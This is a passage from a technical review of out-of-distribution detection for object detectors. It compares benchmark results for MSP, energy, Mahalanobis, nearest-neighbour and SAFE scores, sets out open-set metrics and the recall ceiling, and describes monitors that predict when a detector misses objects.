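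*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence. Huseljic and colleagues ran detectors pre-trained on COCO on OpenImages photographs containing none of the 80 COCO classes and examined the raw outputs before filtering. Both DETR and Faster R-CNN mostly predicted background with high probability, so their outputs could not distinguish a flock of sheep on the road from an empty road. This fits with the confident mistakes above if the detectors label most candidate boxes on unknown objects as background and the few that survive filtering are the confident errors. But the method may exaggerate the pattern, because it counted an object with no matching box as a background prediction with 100% probability.

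They also measured how filtering changes Faster R-CNN's probabilities on known classes. Before filtering, the detector was underconfident about objects. For example, more than 60% of boxes with a giraffe probability of 0.6 were correct. After the detection threshold and NMS, it was overconfident. With all 80 classes, the average calibration error across classes rose from 0.011 to 0.036. The threshold alone can hardly explain this, since it doesn't change how often boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are right. NMS and the rules for matching boxes to objects are more likely causes, because several boxes on the same giraffe could all count as correct before filtering, but only one could afterwards.

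### The 2022 benchmark

The benchmark that Du and colleagues introduced with VOS became the standard test for OOD scores on detectors. It uses two Faster R-CNN detectors, one trained on VOC (20 known classes, 16,551 training images) and the other on BDD100K (10 known classes, 69,853 training images). The in-distribution test sets contain 4,952 images for VOC and 10,000 for BDD100K. The OOD test images come from COCO (930 for the VOC detector and 1,880 for the BDD100K detector) and OpenImages (1,761 for each detector).

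In the instructions Du and colleagues published with their code, the detector first runs on the known test images, which also sets the detection threshold. It then runs on the unknown images with standard NMS. Each remaining box gets an OOD score, and FPR95 and AUROC measure how well these scores separate the boxes from the two runs.

| Known classes | Unknown images | MSP: FPR95 / AUROC | ODIN: FPR95 / AUROC | Energy: FPR95 / AUROC |
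|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO | 70.99% / 83.45% | 59.82% / 82.20% | 56.89% / 83.69% |
| VOC | OpenImages | 73.13% / 81.91% | 63.14% / 82.59% | 58.69% / 82.98% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 80.94% / 75.87% | 62.85% / 74.44% | 60.06% / 77.48% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 79.04% / 77.38% | 58.92% / 76.61% | 54.97% / 79.60% |

All three scores are far above chance. They transfer to softmax boxes in the sense that their FPR95 values are in the same range as on ImageNet classifiers. Softmax does not cause the damage here that it does in multi-label classifiers, probably because a box usually has one correct class.

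The scores perform poorly in practice. At the threshold that keeps 95% of the boxes on known images, even energy accepts 55% to 60% of the boxes on unknown images. Suppose a car's detector draws 1,000 boxes on known objects and 10 on unknown ones during a drive. At the rates for BDD100K and COCO, energy would flag about 50 of the known objects and 4 of the unknown ones. Only about one warning in 14 would concern an unknown object, and 6 of the 10 unknown objects would be accepted as known.

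Energy lowers FPR95 by 14 to 24 points compared with MSP but raises AUROC by at most about two points. ODIN's FPR95 is always much lower than MSP's, but its AUROC is also lower in three of the four rows. As in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, the benefit is concentrated among the lowest-scoring known items. The gap between ODIN and energy is less certain. The paper gives no spread for these rows, but the FPR95 of its own method had a standard deviation of up to 2.9 points over three training runs, about the size of the gap on VOC with COCO.

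The comparison also includes scores based on a box's features, and their results vary much more between the two detectors. Montoya and colleagues later found known objects in images that were supposed to contain only unknown ones, which makes all the figures less exact.

The benchmark also doesn't test mixed images like the photograph of three cars and a moose. Du and colleagues selected unknown images that contain no known classes, so in principle every box on them should be rejected. The score has to be computed per box, but the benchmark doesn't check whether it can accept one box and reject another in the same image. In the BDD100K results, the known and unknown boxes also differ in source as well as class, because the known ones come from a car's camera and the unknown ones from everyday photographs. One would expect this to make the task easier, yet AUROC is lower than with VOC.

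In 2021, Miller and colleagues proposed a design that tests on mixed images, where known and unknown objects can appear side by side. They treat the first 15 VOC classes as known and the other five as unknown, remove every training image that shows one of those five, and test on the original VOC test images. They do the same with COCO, using 50 known and 30 unknown classes.

Removing the training images matters because a detector learns to treat unlabelled objects in them as background. Miller and colleagues call classes that appear unlabelled in training images "known unknowns" and classes that never appear in training "unknown unknowns". VOC photographs probably contain unlabelled laptops and cups, so a benchmark that takes its unknown objects from COCO mixes the two kinds.

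### Averaging several passes

Before energy scores were applied to detectors, researchers tried to get better probabilities from the softmax itself. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and is normally active only during training. Miller and colleagues left it on after training and passed each image through an SSD detector up to 42 times, so that each pass used a slightly different network.

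They grouped boxes from different passes if their IoU was at least 0.95 and averaged the softmax outputs in each group. The average $q$ has the entropy

$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when many classes share it. If one pass classifies a moose as a horse and another classifies it as a cow, each output may have low entropy, but their average has higher entropy because the probability is split between the two classes. The method rejects groups whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

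The main test used 30,000 computer-generated images of indoor scenes with 182 kinds of object, 100 of which were unknown to a detector trained on COCO. An open-set error is an accepted detection that gives an unknown object a known label. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a higher score is better.

| Detector | F1 score | Open-set errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 0.220 | 18,331 |
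| SSD with an entropy threshold, one pass | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| Dropout, 10 passes, at the ordinary SSD's F1 score | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| Dropout, 42 passes, at its best F1 score | 0.309 | 32,034 |

At the same F1 score, ten passes reduce open-set errors by 55%. But an entropy threshold on a single pass already reduces them by 31% with almost no extra computation, so only part of the improvement comes from sampling. In the last row, where Miller and colleagues chose the threshold for the best F1 score, 42 passes found many more known objects but also made far more open-set errors than the ordinary detector. The strict grouping rule often leaves several groups per object, which also inflates the counts.

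In one photograph from a robot on a university campus, the ordinary SSD found a person but labelled a drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times. An entropy threshold on the single pass removed the person and kept two of the refrigerator detections. When the detector averaged over dropout samples, the same threshold kept the person and removed all the refrigerator detections.

However, sampling is slow. Each pass took 0.05 seconds, so 42 passes take about two seconds per image. According to Miller and colleagues (2021), sampling methods typically slow a detector from 30 to 5 frames per second. The benefit may also depend on the detector, since they report that Dhamija and colleagues found dropout sampling harmful on Faster R-CNN.

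### Calibration when conditions change

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the boxes with a pedestrian probability of 0.8 contain pedestrians. Calibration on known data guarantees nothing about an unknown object such as a moose, because it is an average over objects like those in the calibration images. It does affect what accuracy a given threshold corresponds to, which can change even when there are no unknown objects.

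Huseljic and colleagues tested this with OpenImages photographs of the same classes that the detectors had learned from COCO. For ten traffic classes, the calibration error of the top prediction rose from 0.036 to 0.067 for DETR and from 0.057 to 0.135 for Faster R-CNN with the usual filtering. Mean average precision also fell, from 48.8% to 38.1% for DETR. With only two classes, giraffe and elephant, both detectors were slightly more accurate on the new photographs, and their calibration errors were the same or lower. These photographs were easier because the objects were about 50% larger and there were fewer per image.

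On the traffic images, the entropy of the outputs hardly changed between COCO and OpenImages, although the predictions were less accurate on OpenImages. An entropy threshold set on COCO would therefore accept about as many boxes on OpenImages, and more of them would be wrong. The same could happen with an OOD threshold that is set to accept 95% of known boxes in good weather and then used in fog.

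Part of the miscalibration comes from DETR giving known objects too much probability and the background class too little. Huseljic and colleagues retrained the last layers with a higher weight on background in the loss, which improved calibration and slightly raised mean average precision on the two animal classes. They did not test the retrained detectors on unknown objects. A higher background probability might stop a detector from labeling a moose as a horse, but the detector would then output no box for the moose.

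## Unknown objects that the detector never reports

Training treats unlabelled objects as background, so a detector that draws no box around an unlabelled moose is doing what it was trained to do. This is the right behaviour for counting cars, but it is a problem for noticing unknown obstacles, because out-of-distribution detection assumes that every unknown input receives a score and the moose receives none.

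### The recall ceiling

Suppose a set of test images contains 100 unknown objects and the detector draws boxes around 20 of them. A perfect OOD score ranks these 20 boxes below every box on a known object, so its AUROC is 100% and its FPR95 is 0%. Neither metric counts the 80 objects the detector missed, because they have no boxes to score.

In general, if the detector boxes a share $b$ of the unknown objects and the OOD score accepts a share $e$ of those as known, the share it finds is

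$$R_U = b\,(1 - e)$$

The share of unknown objects found can never exceed $b$, the share that the detector boxes, however good the score. In the 2022 benchmark, the energy score accepted about 57% of the VOC detector's boxes on COCO images as in-distribution. With $b = 0.2$ and $e = 0.57$, it would find 9 of the 100 objects, and a perfect score would find 20. If the detector boxed 60 of the objects, the same energy score would find 26.

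### Counting found, mislabelled and ignored objects

In open-set detection, a detector has to box unknown objects and label them "unknown". The metrics used in this research count labelled objects instead of predicted boxes, and Montoya and colleagues apply them to OOD scores. A labelled unknown object counts as found if a box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with it and the OOD score flags that box. It counts as mislabelled if the overlapping box keeps a known class, and as ignored if no box reaches that IoU.

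Suppose the score flags 12 of the 20 boxed objects and leaves the other 8 with a known class such as "horse". It also flags 4 boxes that match no labelled unknown object. The images also contain known objects, and the detector outputs 400 other boxes with known classes, some right and some wrong.

| Metric | Definition | Example | Effect of unlabelled unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | Found objects / all labelled unknown objects | 12% | Leaves them out, whether found or ignored |
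| Unknown precision | Found objects / all boxes flagged as unknown | 75% | Too low, because a correct flag counts as false |
| Absolute open-set error | Number of mislabelled unknown objects | 8 | Too low, because mislabelled ones do not count |
| Normalised open-set error (nOSE) | Mislabelled objects / all labelled unknown objects | 8% | Leaves them out of both numbers |
| Wilderness impact | Mislabelled unknown objects / other boxes with known classes | 2% | Too low, because they count as ordinary false detections |

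*Knowing the Unknown* (2026) traces wilderness impact to Dhamija and colleagues and absolute open-set error to Miller and colleagues' work on dropout. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) gives the formula for wilderness impact as

$$\text{WI} = \frac{FP_u}{TP_k + FP_k}$$

where $FP_u$ counts the false detections caused by unknown objects, and $TP_k$ and $FP_k$ count the true and false detections of known classes. Researchers usually compute it at the confidence level where the detector finds 80% of the known objects. It depends on the mix of objects in the test set, since the same 8 errors give 2% next to 400 known-class boxes but 0.2% next to 4,000. The absolute error grows with the size of the test set, which is why Montoya and colleagues introduced the normalised version.

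Unknown recall and nOSE add up to $b$, the share of unknown objects that get a box, which is the ceiling on unknown recall. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 can show this ceiling. Unknown precision should be reported with recall, because a score that flags only one box, correctly, has a precision of 100%.

Recall is also easy to inflate, because a detector can raise it by predicting many unknown boxes. *Knowing the Unknown* therefore allows at most 100 boxes per image. Even with such a cap, detectors can divide their boxes differently between known and unknown objects. *NEST* (2026) attributes part of its gain in unknown recall to using more of the 100 boxes for unknown predictions. With the same number of unknown predictions as each competitor, it still finds 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects.

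All five metrics need complete labels, which large image collections rarely have. If 3 of the 4 supposed false alarms in the example were on unlabelled unknown objects, the true precision would be 15 out of 16, or 94%. AUROC and FPR95 avoid this problem because, on an image without known classes, every box is wrong whether or not anyone labelled the object underneath. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kinds of metric.

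### Images without a single box

Montoya and colleagues first checked how many images in the 2022 benchmark's unknown sets produce no box. The table gives the percentages for an ordinary Faster R-CNN and for one trained with VOS.

| Detector | VOC detector, OpenImages | VOC detector, COCO | BDD100K detector, OpenImages | BDD100K detector, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 27.4% | 35.8% | 59.2% | 45.3% |
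| Faster R-CNN with VOS | 24.1% | 32.6% | 53.7% | 40.4% |

For the ordinary BDD100K detector, the published AUROC and FPR95 on OpenImages are therefore computed from only about 40% of the images. The other images can't worsen either metric, even if each shows a large unknown object.

A detector can also miss the unknown object in an image where it reports a box. In one example from Montoya and colleagues, the detector misses camels but mistakenly reports a car.

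### The FindMeIfYouCan benchmark

To measure ignored objects, Montoya and colleagues rebuilt the unknown test sets. They removed images that show a known class, first by label and then by hand. They divided the images for the VOC detector into "near" images, which contain a class that resembles a known one, and "far" images, which don't. For example, a zebra resembles a horse, a laptop resembles a television, and a bed resembles a couch. The researchers then added more hand-checked images to each group.

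For the BDD100K detector, they removed only the images with people. They call these sets "farther" because, as measured with CLIP, they are less similar to the driving scenes than the other sets are to VOC. The six sets contain 7,767 images.

The experiments cover both versions of Faster R-CNN, the smallest YOLOv8, and RT-DETR, a fast descendant of DETR. The OOD scores belong to four families:

- Output-based scores use only the logits or probabilities. They are MSP, energy and GEN, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes.
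- Feature-based scores, such as Mahalanobis, use the feature vector just before the last layer.
- Mixed scores combine features and logits, for example by clipping unusually large features before computing the energy.
- A latent-space score, LaRD, uses features from further inside the network.

YOLOv8 does not produce a separate final feature vector for each box, which rules out the feature-based and mixed families. For each score, Montoya and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the boxes on known images.

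Averaged over detectors, the scores correctly flag about 14% of near unknown objects. On the farther sets, output-based and mixed scores flag about 3%, and feature-based and latent-space scores about 9%. The detectors draw no box around most unknown objects. The next table separates these misses from objects that get a box but are not flagged as unknown. In each cell, the first number is the share of labelled unknown objects that get a box (unknown recall plus nOSE, calculated from the MSP results), and the second is the highest unknown recall that any tested score reached.

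| Unknown images | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 44% / 26% | 43% / 19% | 24% / 23% |
| OpenImages, near | 35% / 17% | 34% / 11% | 32% / 25% |
| COCO, far | 20% / 11% | 24% / 13% | 7% / 7% |
| OpenImages, far | 13% / 7% | 17% / 7% | 16% / 13% |
| COCO, farther | 5% / 4% | 6% / 5% | 27% / 25% |
| OpenImages, farther | 4% / 3% | 5% / 5% | 17% / 15% |

The first number varies by up to six points depending on the score used, perhaps because several boxes can match one object. The second is optimistic because the best score is chosen after seeing the results. Even so, on the farther sets and most of the RT-DETR results, the best score comes close to the ceiling, so a better score could hardly increase the number of objects found there.

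These results include real cases of the opening example. For the RT-DETR trained on BDD100K, the Mahalanobis score separates known boxes from boxes on the OpenImages set with an AUROC of 99.7% and an FPR95 of 1.1%, but the unknown recall is 14.9%. On the same images, the ordinary Faster R-CNN with LaRD has an AUROC of 97.7% and an unknown recall of 3.4%.

The share of images with a box is also a poor guide to the share of unknown objects with one. The ordinary BDD100K detector draws at least one box on roughly half of the COCO images but boxes only about 5% of the labelled unknown objects. Of the boxes that the energy score flags, 23% match a labelled unknown object on the farther COCO set, compared with 76% on the near set. Some of the other boxes may lie on unlabelled objects, but we cannot confirm this from these labels.

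AUROC and FPR95 give some indication of unknown recall. Across all the experiments, Montoya and colleagues found that both metrics correlated moderately (0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value) with unknown recall, nOSE and the average precision for unknown objects. Neither correlated with unknown precision.

### Why resemblance helps and hurts

The VOC detectors draw a box around near objects 1.8 to 3.2 times as often as around far ones. A zebra resembles a horse enough that its "horse" probability exceeds the detection threshold, so the detector keeps its box. A far object resembles no known class, so the detector discards it along with the background. Near unknowns are usually harder in image classification, where every image gets a score and only confusion with a known class matters. In detection, an unknown object gets a score because of that same resemblance.

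It also means that near objects get wrong labels more often. With the ordinary Faster R-CNN and the energy score, 16.0% of near COCO objects and 9.8% of far ones get a known class. Montoya and colleagues conclude that near objects are easier to confuse with known ones, but nOSE divides by all unknown objects, including those without a box. Among the objects that do get a box, the energy score mislabels 39% of the near ones and 50% of the far ones on COCO, and 54% and 47% on OpenImages. Near objects therefore get more wrong labels mainly because they get more boxes, and the results don't consistently show that near objects with boxes are harder to reject than far ones.

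The comparison with the farther sets is harder to interpret because both the detector and the images change. A detector trained on driving scenes has only ten classes and has learned to detect small objects on roads. RT-DETR is an exception to the pattern, boxing 27% of the farther COCO objects but only 7% of the far ones.

RT-DETR's results on COCO images are weak evidence about truly unknown objects, because Montoya and colleagues started from a version pre-trained on COCO. The network had already been trained on labelled zebras and laptops before it was fine-tuned on VOC or BDD100K, so its features may separate these classes unusually well.

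### MSP and energy on sigmoid detectors

The 2022 benchmark tested only Faster R-CNN, which has a softmax. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR score each class separately, and the ranking of MSP and energy reverses on them. Each cell gives the FPR95 of MSP, then of energy.

| Unknown images | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 88.3% / 45.5% | 64.0% / 95.2% | 21.7% / 97.7% |
| OpenImages, near | 90.4% / 57.9% | 67.4% / 96.1% | 79.0% / 96.3% |
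| COCO, far | 88.0% / 56.2% | 73.7% / 91.3% | 58.3% / 92.6% |
| OpenImages, far | 87.9% / 52.6% | 74.4% / 92.4% | 67.3% / 96.7% |
| COCO, farther | 77.7% / 64.4% | 77.1% / 91.1% | 60.9% / 97.4% |
| OpenImages, farther | 76.8% / 60.3% | 75.4% / 91.5% | 57.2% / 96.2% |

On RT-DETR, energy has an unknown recall of 0.0% on all six sets, while MSP finds between 5% and 21% of the objects.

The detection threshold probably explains much of this. Boxes have already been filtered by their highest class logit, and energy closely follows that logit, so it adds little information. MSP depends on the gap between the highest logit and the others, and in a tight box, other high logits suggest that the class is uncertain.

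MaxLogit should then fail in the same way as energy, and it does on a YOLO detector trained on VOC and tested on OpenImages. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 71.6% for MSP, 93.1% for energy and 92.2% for MaxLogit. The scores that improved OOD detection for multi-label image classifiers thus do worse than MSP on this detector's boxes, even though both kinds of network use sigmoids.

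### Known objects in the unknown test sets

Wu and colleagues also checked the labels of the 2022 benchmark by running a detector that recognises over 500 OpenImages categories on 1,852 of the benchmark's OpenImages pictures. The detector found 220 objects of known classes in 104 of the pictures (5.6%). The benchmark counts a correct box around a car in one of these pictures as a false detection, and if an OOD score accepts the box, that counts as a failure.

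The paper's abstract gives the share of known objects in the unknown test sets as "up to 13% of objects". More exactly, known objects make up 12.75% of the objects that the VOC detector reported and 13.77% of those that the BDD100K detector reported. Their share of all visible objects in the images must be much smaller, since detectors report known objects far more readily than unknown ones.

Wu and colleagues report that the faulty images raise FPR95 by 9.85 points for VOC and 5.58 points for BDD100K. They do not name the score they used, and the effect depends on it. With the VOC detector of the 2022 benchmark, energy accepts 58.7% of the boxes on OpenImages, or 587 out of 1,000. If 128 of those 1,000 boxes are really on known objects and energy accepts them all, removing them leaves 459 accepted out of 872, or 52.6%. Boxes on known objects can therefore account for at most about six points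 of energy's FPR95. For MSP, which starts at 73.1%, the limit is about four points.

The old scores don't always do better on Montoya and colleagues' cleaned sets either. For BDD100K, they used the Faster R-CNN that Du and colleagues had released and removed less than 4% of the images, but energy's FPR95 was 64.4% on COCO and 60.3% on OpenImages, four to five points higher than the published values. Differences in how two groups run the same test seem to matter about as much as the label errors.

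The known test sets have the opposite fault: some of their images contain unknown objects, such as a camel or a penguin. Wu and colleagues estimate that this is true of 8.7% of the VOC images and 16.5% of the BDD100K images. These figures are approximate because they come from another detector's predictions. If the detector boxes a camel as a horse and the OOD score rejects it, the test counts a known object as wrongly rejected. If the threshold is allowed to reject 50 of 1,000 boxes on known images, and 20 of those 50 contain unknown objects, it can reject only 30 known objects. The threshold therefore has to be looser, and it accepts more unknown objects.

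Unusual examples of known classes also loosen the threshold. After Wu and colleagues removed such outliers, for instance birds with rare shapes or colours, FPR95 on the YOLO detector fell from 71.6% to 68.0% for MSP and from 53.8% to 44.7% for a nearest-neighbour score on features. It stayed at 93% for energy. Removing these outliers is harder to justify than removing mislabelled images, because they do belong to the known classes and a deployed detector will encounter some.

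### Lowering the detection threshold

Montoya and colleagues suggest raising the ceiling by lowering the detection threshold, which would keep more boxes for the OOD score to evaluate, but they don't test this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which changing the threshold changes the number of correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects together.

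Wu and colleagues compared Faster R-CNN's usual rule, which ignores the background probability, with a stricter one that discards a box if "background" is its most probable class, and measured the effect on known classes.

| Known classes | Boxes kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Only if background is not the top class | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| VOC | Regardless of background | 54.4% | 69.7% |
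| BDD100K | Only if background is not the top class | 76.2% | 63.9% |
| BDD100K | Regardless of background | 61.3% | 71.6% |

For every 100 labelled VOC objects, the looser rule finds about 5 more and adds about 30 false boxes. On BDD100K, it finds about 8 more and adds 25 false boxes. It will probably add more false boxes for each unknown object it finds, because the detector was trained to box known objects and suppress everything else.

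More boxes also make it harder to separate known from unknown objects with an OOD score. The usual test counts every box on an in-distribution image as known, including the new false ones on road and sky. Accepting 95% of these boxes then requires a lower OOD threshold, which lets more unknown objects pass as known. A system can avoid this by keeping the old detection threshold for known labels and treating the extra boxes only as candidates for "unknown". But it then has to distinguish an unknown object, such as a moose, from empty road. MSP and energy were not designed for this, and both the moose and the road can have a low probability for every known class. *Beyond Known Objects* uses objectness instead, labelling a box "unknown" if its class confidence is low but its objectness is high.

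Nor can a lower threshold recover objects that the region proposal network has already dropped.

### Predicting that the detector missed something

Several papers from 2026 leave the detector's boxes alone and train a second network, a monitor, to predict whether the detector has missed an object. The monitor gives a warning for the whole image, so it can work even if the detector outputs nothing.

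*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for people missed by YOLOv8. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained without labels. Two small networks map these features into a common 64-dimensional space. Training pulls their outputs together on COCO images where YOLOv8 finds every person and pushes them apart on images where it misses at least one. A wide angle between the outputs is a warning that YOLOv8 may have missed someone.

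At a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 detected 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The increase comes from rejecting images on which the detector does badly, not from finding more people. The rejected images may often be crowded ones, because a single missed person makes an image count as a failure.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried three feature-based OOD scores on the same task and got AUROCs between 52% and 54%, against 93% for the trained monitor. A person whom YOLOv8 misses in an ordinary COCO photograph is usually small, hidden or in a crowd, while the image as a whole is familiar. OOD detection and predicting missed objects are therefore different problems, at least when the missed objects belong to known classes.

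The detector's own confidence helps more in some cases than in others. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained monitors to recognise driving images in which the detector had missed at least one vehicle or person. One kind of monitor used only the detector's softmax confidence scores, while Keser and Knoll's own monitor used features from four layers of the network.

| Dataset | Detector | AUROC, softmax scores | AUROC, features from four layers |
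|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 73.5% | 84.2% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 70.1% | 71.6% |

The internal features help considerably on KITTI, a collection of about 7,500 labelled street images, but hardly at all on the larger and more varied BDD100K. In these experiments, a trained monitor takes the confidence scores as input. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) instead used low maximum confidence directly as a sign of missed objects in laser scans from cars, and got an AUROC of 43.6%, worse than chance. The paper suggests that scenes with missed objects tend to contain more objects overall, which raises the highest confidence.

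Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor summarises the detector's internal activity over four successive scans, which raised the AUROC from 68.6% for a single scan to 70.4%. When set to catch 95% of the scans with a missed object, it also raises an alarm on 75.9% of the scans without one. The test set has 918 scans with a missed object and 5,101 without, so the monitor would give about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. That means 18% of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% for alarms raised at random. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safeguard in its own right.

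None of these monitors has been trained to recognize when the detector misses an unknown object. All three papers define a miss by the labels of known classes, so an image on which the detector finds every car but overlooks a moose becomes a training example of correct detection. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on unfamiliar styles, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, but the objects they counted were still people, a known class. Person recall averaged 34.2% on accepted images, against 29.1% without the monitor.

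## Scoring a box by its features

Boxes with identical logits can have clearly different feature vectors just before the detector's last layer. Feature-based scores measure how far a box's feature vector $h$ lies from those of known objects in the training data. If no training horse has features like the moose's, the score can flag the box despite its high horse logit.

A feature-based score still needs a box, so the recall ceiling is the same as for logit-based scores.

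### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

The Mahalanobis score is based on the distance from a box's features to the closest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. Du and colleagues estimate the class means $\mu_k$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes from the $N$ training boxes, $N_k$ of which belong to class $k$:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h_i-\mu_k)(h_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

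The distance of a new box is

$$D(h) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)}$$

and the OOD score is $-D(h)$, so that higher again means more likely known. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks differences in directions where known objects vary a lot and magnifies them where known objects are nearly all alike. If the features of each class really follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, then $-D^2/2$ is, up to a constant, the log density of $h$ under the class that fits it best.

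The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. As Montoya and colleagues define it, each feature vector is first scaled to length one, $z = h/\lVert h \rVert$. The distance is then

$$D_{\text{NN}}(h) = \lVert z - z_{(m)} \rVert$$

where $z_{(m)}$ is the $m$-th closest scaled vector in the training data. Using the tenth or hundredth neighbour instead of the first keeps one odd training box from making a whole region look familiar.

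For an example with two features, suppose the horse logit equals the first feature and the car logit is its negative, so the second feature affects neither logit. The training horses have a mean of (4, 1), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, and the cars are far away. The nearest-neighbour score uses three training horses at (2, 1), (4, 1) and (6, 1), with $m = 2$.

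| Box | Features | Horse logit | Ordinary distance to horse mean | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical horse | (4, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Unusual horse | (7, 1) | 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Moose | (4, 3) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 |

The typical horse and the moose have identical logits, so no logit-based score can tell them apart. The ordinary distance separates them but puts the unusual horse further out than the moose. Mahalanobis distance corrects the order because a difference of 3 is unremarkable in the first feature, while a difference of 2 in the second is four standard deviations.

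Expanding the squared distance to class $k$ shows where the extra information comes from:

$$D_k^2 = h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; 2\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;+\; \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is closest, and classification doesn't need it. It is the useful part for OOD detection because it grows when $h$ is unusual in a direction that doesn't distinguish the known classes from one another.

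Neither distance can distinguish a moose from a horse if the network gives them the same features, and ordinary training does not prevent this. Scaling the vectors also discards their length, so a box with features of (0.4, 0.1) has the same $z$ as the typical horse, although its horse logit is only a tenth as high.

### An uneven result on Faster R-CNN

On the 2022 benchmark with COCO as the source of unknown objects, Du and colleagues measured an AUROC of 59.25% for the Mahalanobis score on the VOC detector and 84.92% on the BDD100K detector. The VOC result is not far above chance, and its FPR95 is 96%. Comparing the Mahalanobis score with other scores helps narrow down the cause. The nearest-neighbour and ViM results come from *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), which used the 100th neighbour. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies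 outside the main directions of variation. All values in the comparison are AUROC.

| Score | VOC detector, COCO | VOC detector, OpenImages | BDD100K detector, COCO | BDD100K detector, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 83.7% | 83.0% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.3% | 57.4% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| ViM | 71.9% | 68.7% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86.1% | 85.1% | 87.5% | 88.4% |

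The VOC detector's features evidently contain information about unknown objects, because the nearest-neighbour score is slightly better than energy with this detector. The problem must therefore be how the Mahalanobis score uses the features. It differs from the nearest-neighbour score in two ways, and either could be the cause.

One is the assumption that each class forms a single cluster. If horses seen from the side and horses seen from the front form two separate clusters, their mean lies between them, possibly where there are no horses. A moose whose features fall near that mean has a distance near zero from the horse class. VOC's everyday photographs show its 20 classes in many poses and settings, whereas BDD100K has only ten classes, all seen from a car.

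The other explanation is the length of the vectors. In the example above, an exceptionally clear horse at (12, 1) would have a Mahalanobis distance of 4, the same as the moose. Scaling the vectors to length one removes this problem, because (12, 1) points in almost the same direction as (7, 1). The published figures are consistent with both explanations.

The good result on BDD100K may also arise because the known and unknown boxes come from different kinds of photograph. A feature that reflects lighting, viewpoint or image quality can then separate them without any information about the object's class. All three feature-based scores do better with BDD100K than with VOC, while energy does worse, which fits this explanation. Running the BDD100K detector on everyday photographs of cars, a known class, would test it. If the Mahalanobis score flagged the cars too, it would be detecting covariate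 shift instead of unknown classes.

### SAFE

Wilson and colleagues doubted that the features just before the last layer are the best ones to use. Their method, SAFE, instead takes features from four much earlier layers and trains a small second network to recognise when they look abnormal, while the detector stays frozen.

The choice of layers rests on two findings from image classification. The first concerns how well a network preserves differences between inputs. For two inputs $x$ and $x^*$, the features $f$ should satisfy

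$$L_1\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x^*)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound, which Wilson and colleagues call sensitivity, keeps different inputs from having the same features. Residual connections, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, make a network more sensitive in this sense.

The second finding is that batch normalisation can produce extreme values for unknown objects, which can pass through the network and lead to a high logit for a wrong class. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation, both recorded on the training data. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical value of 2.5 becomes 1, while a value of 5 from an unknown object becomes 6.

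SAFE uses layers that have both properties. In a ResNet-50, the usual backbone of Faster R-CNN in these experiments, these are the four shortcuts that pass their input through a convolution followed by batch normalisation. The other shortcuts copy their input unchanged.

1. The detector processes an ordinary training image and draws its boxes.
2. SAFE makes a second version of the image by adding a small amount of noise that raises the detector's loss:

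$$x^{o} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

   Here $J$ is the loss and $y$ the correct labels. This is the attack that ODIN's pixel change reverses.

3. For each box, SAFE cuts the corresponding region out of the four layers' feature maps, reduces each region to a vector and joins the four vectors into one. It does this for the clean and the altered image, with the same boxes.
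4. A small network with three layers learns to tell the clean vectors from the altered ones. Training takes five passes through the data.
5. In use, each box gets a vector in the same way, and the small network's output between 0 and 1 is the OOD score. Here, higher means more likely unknown.

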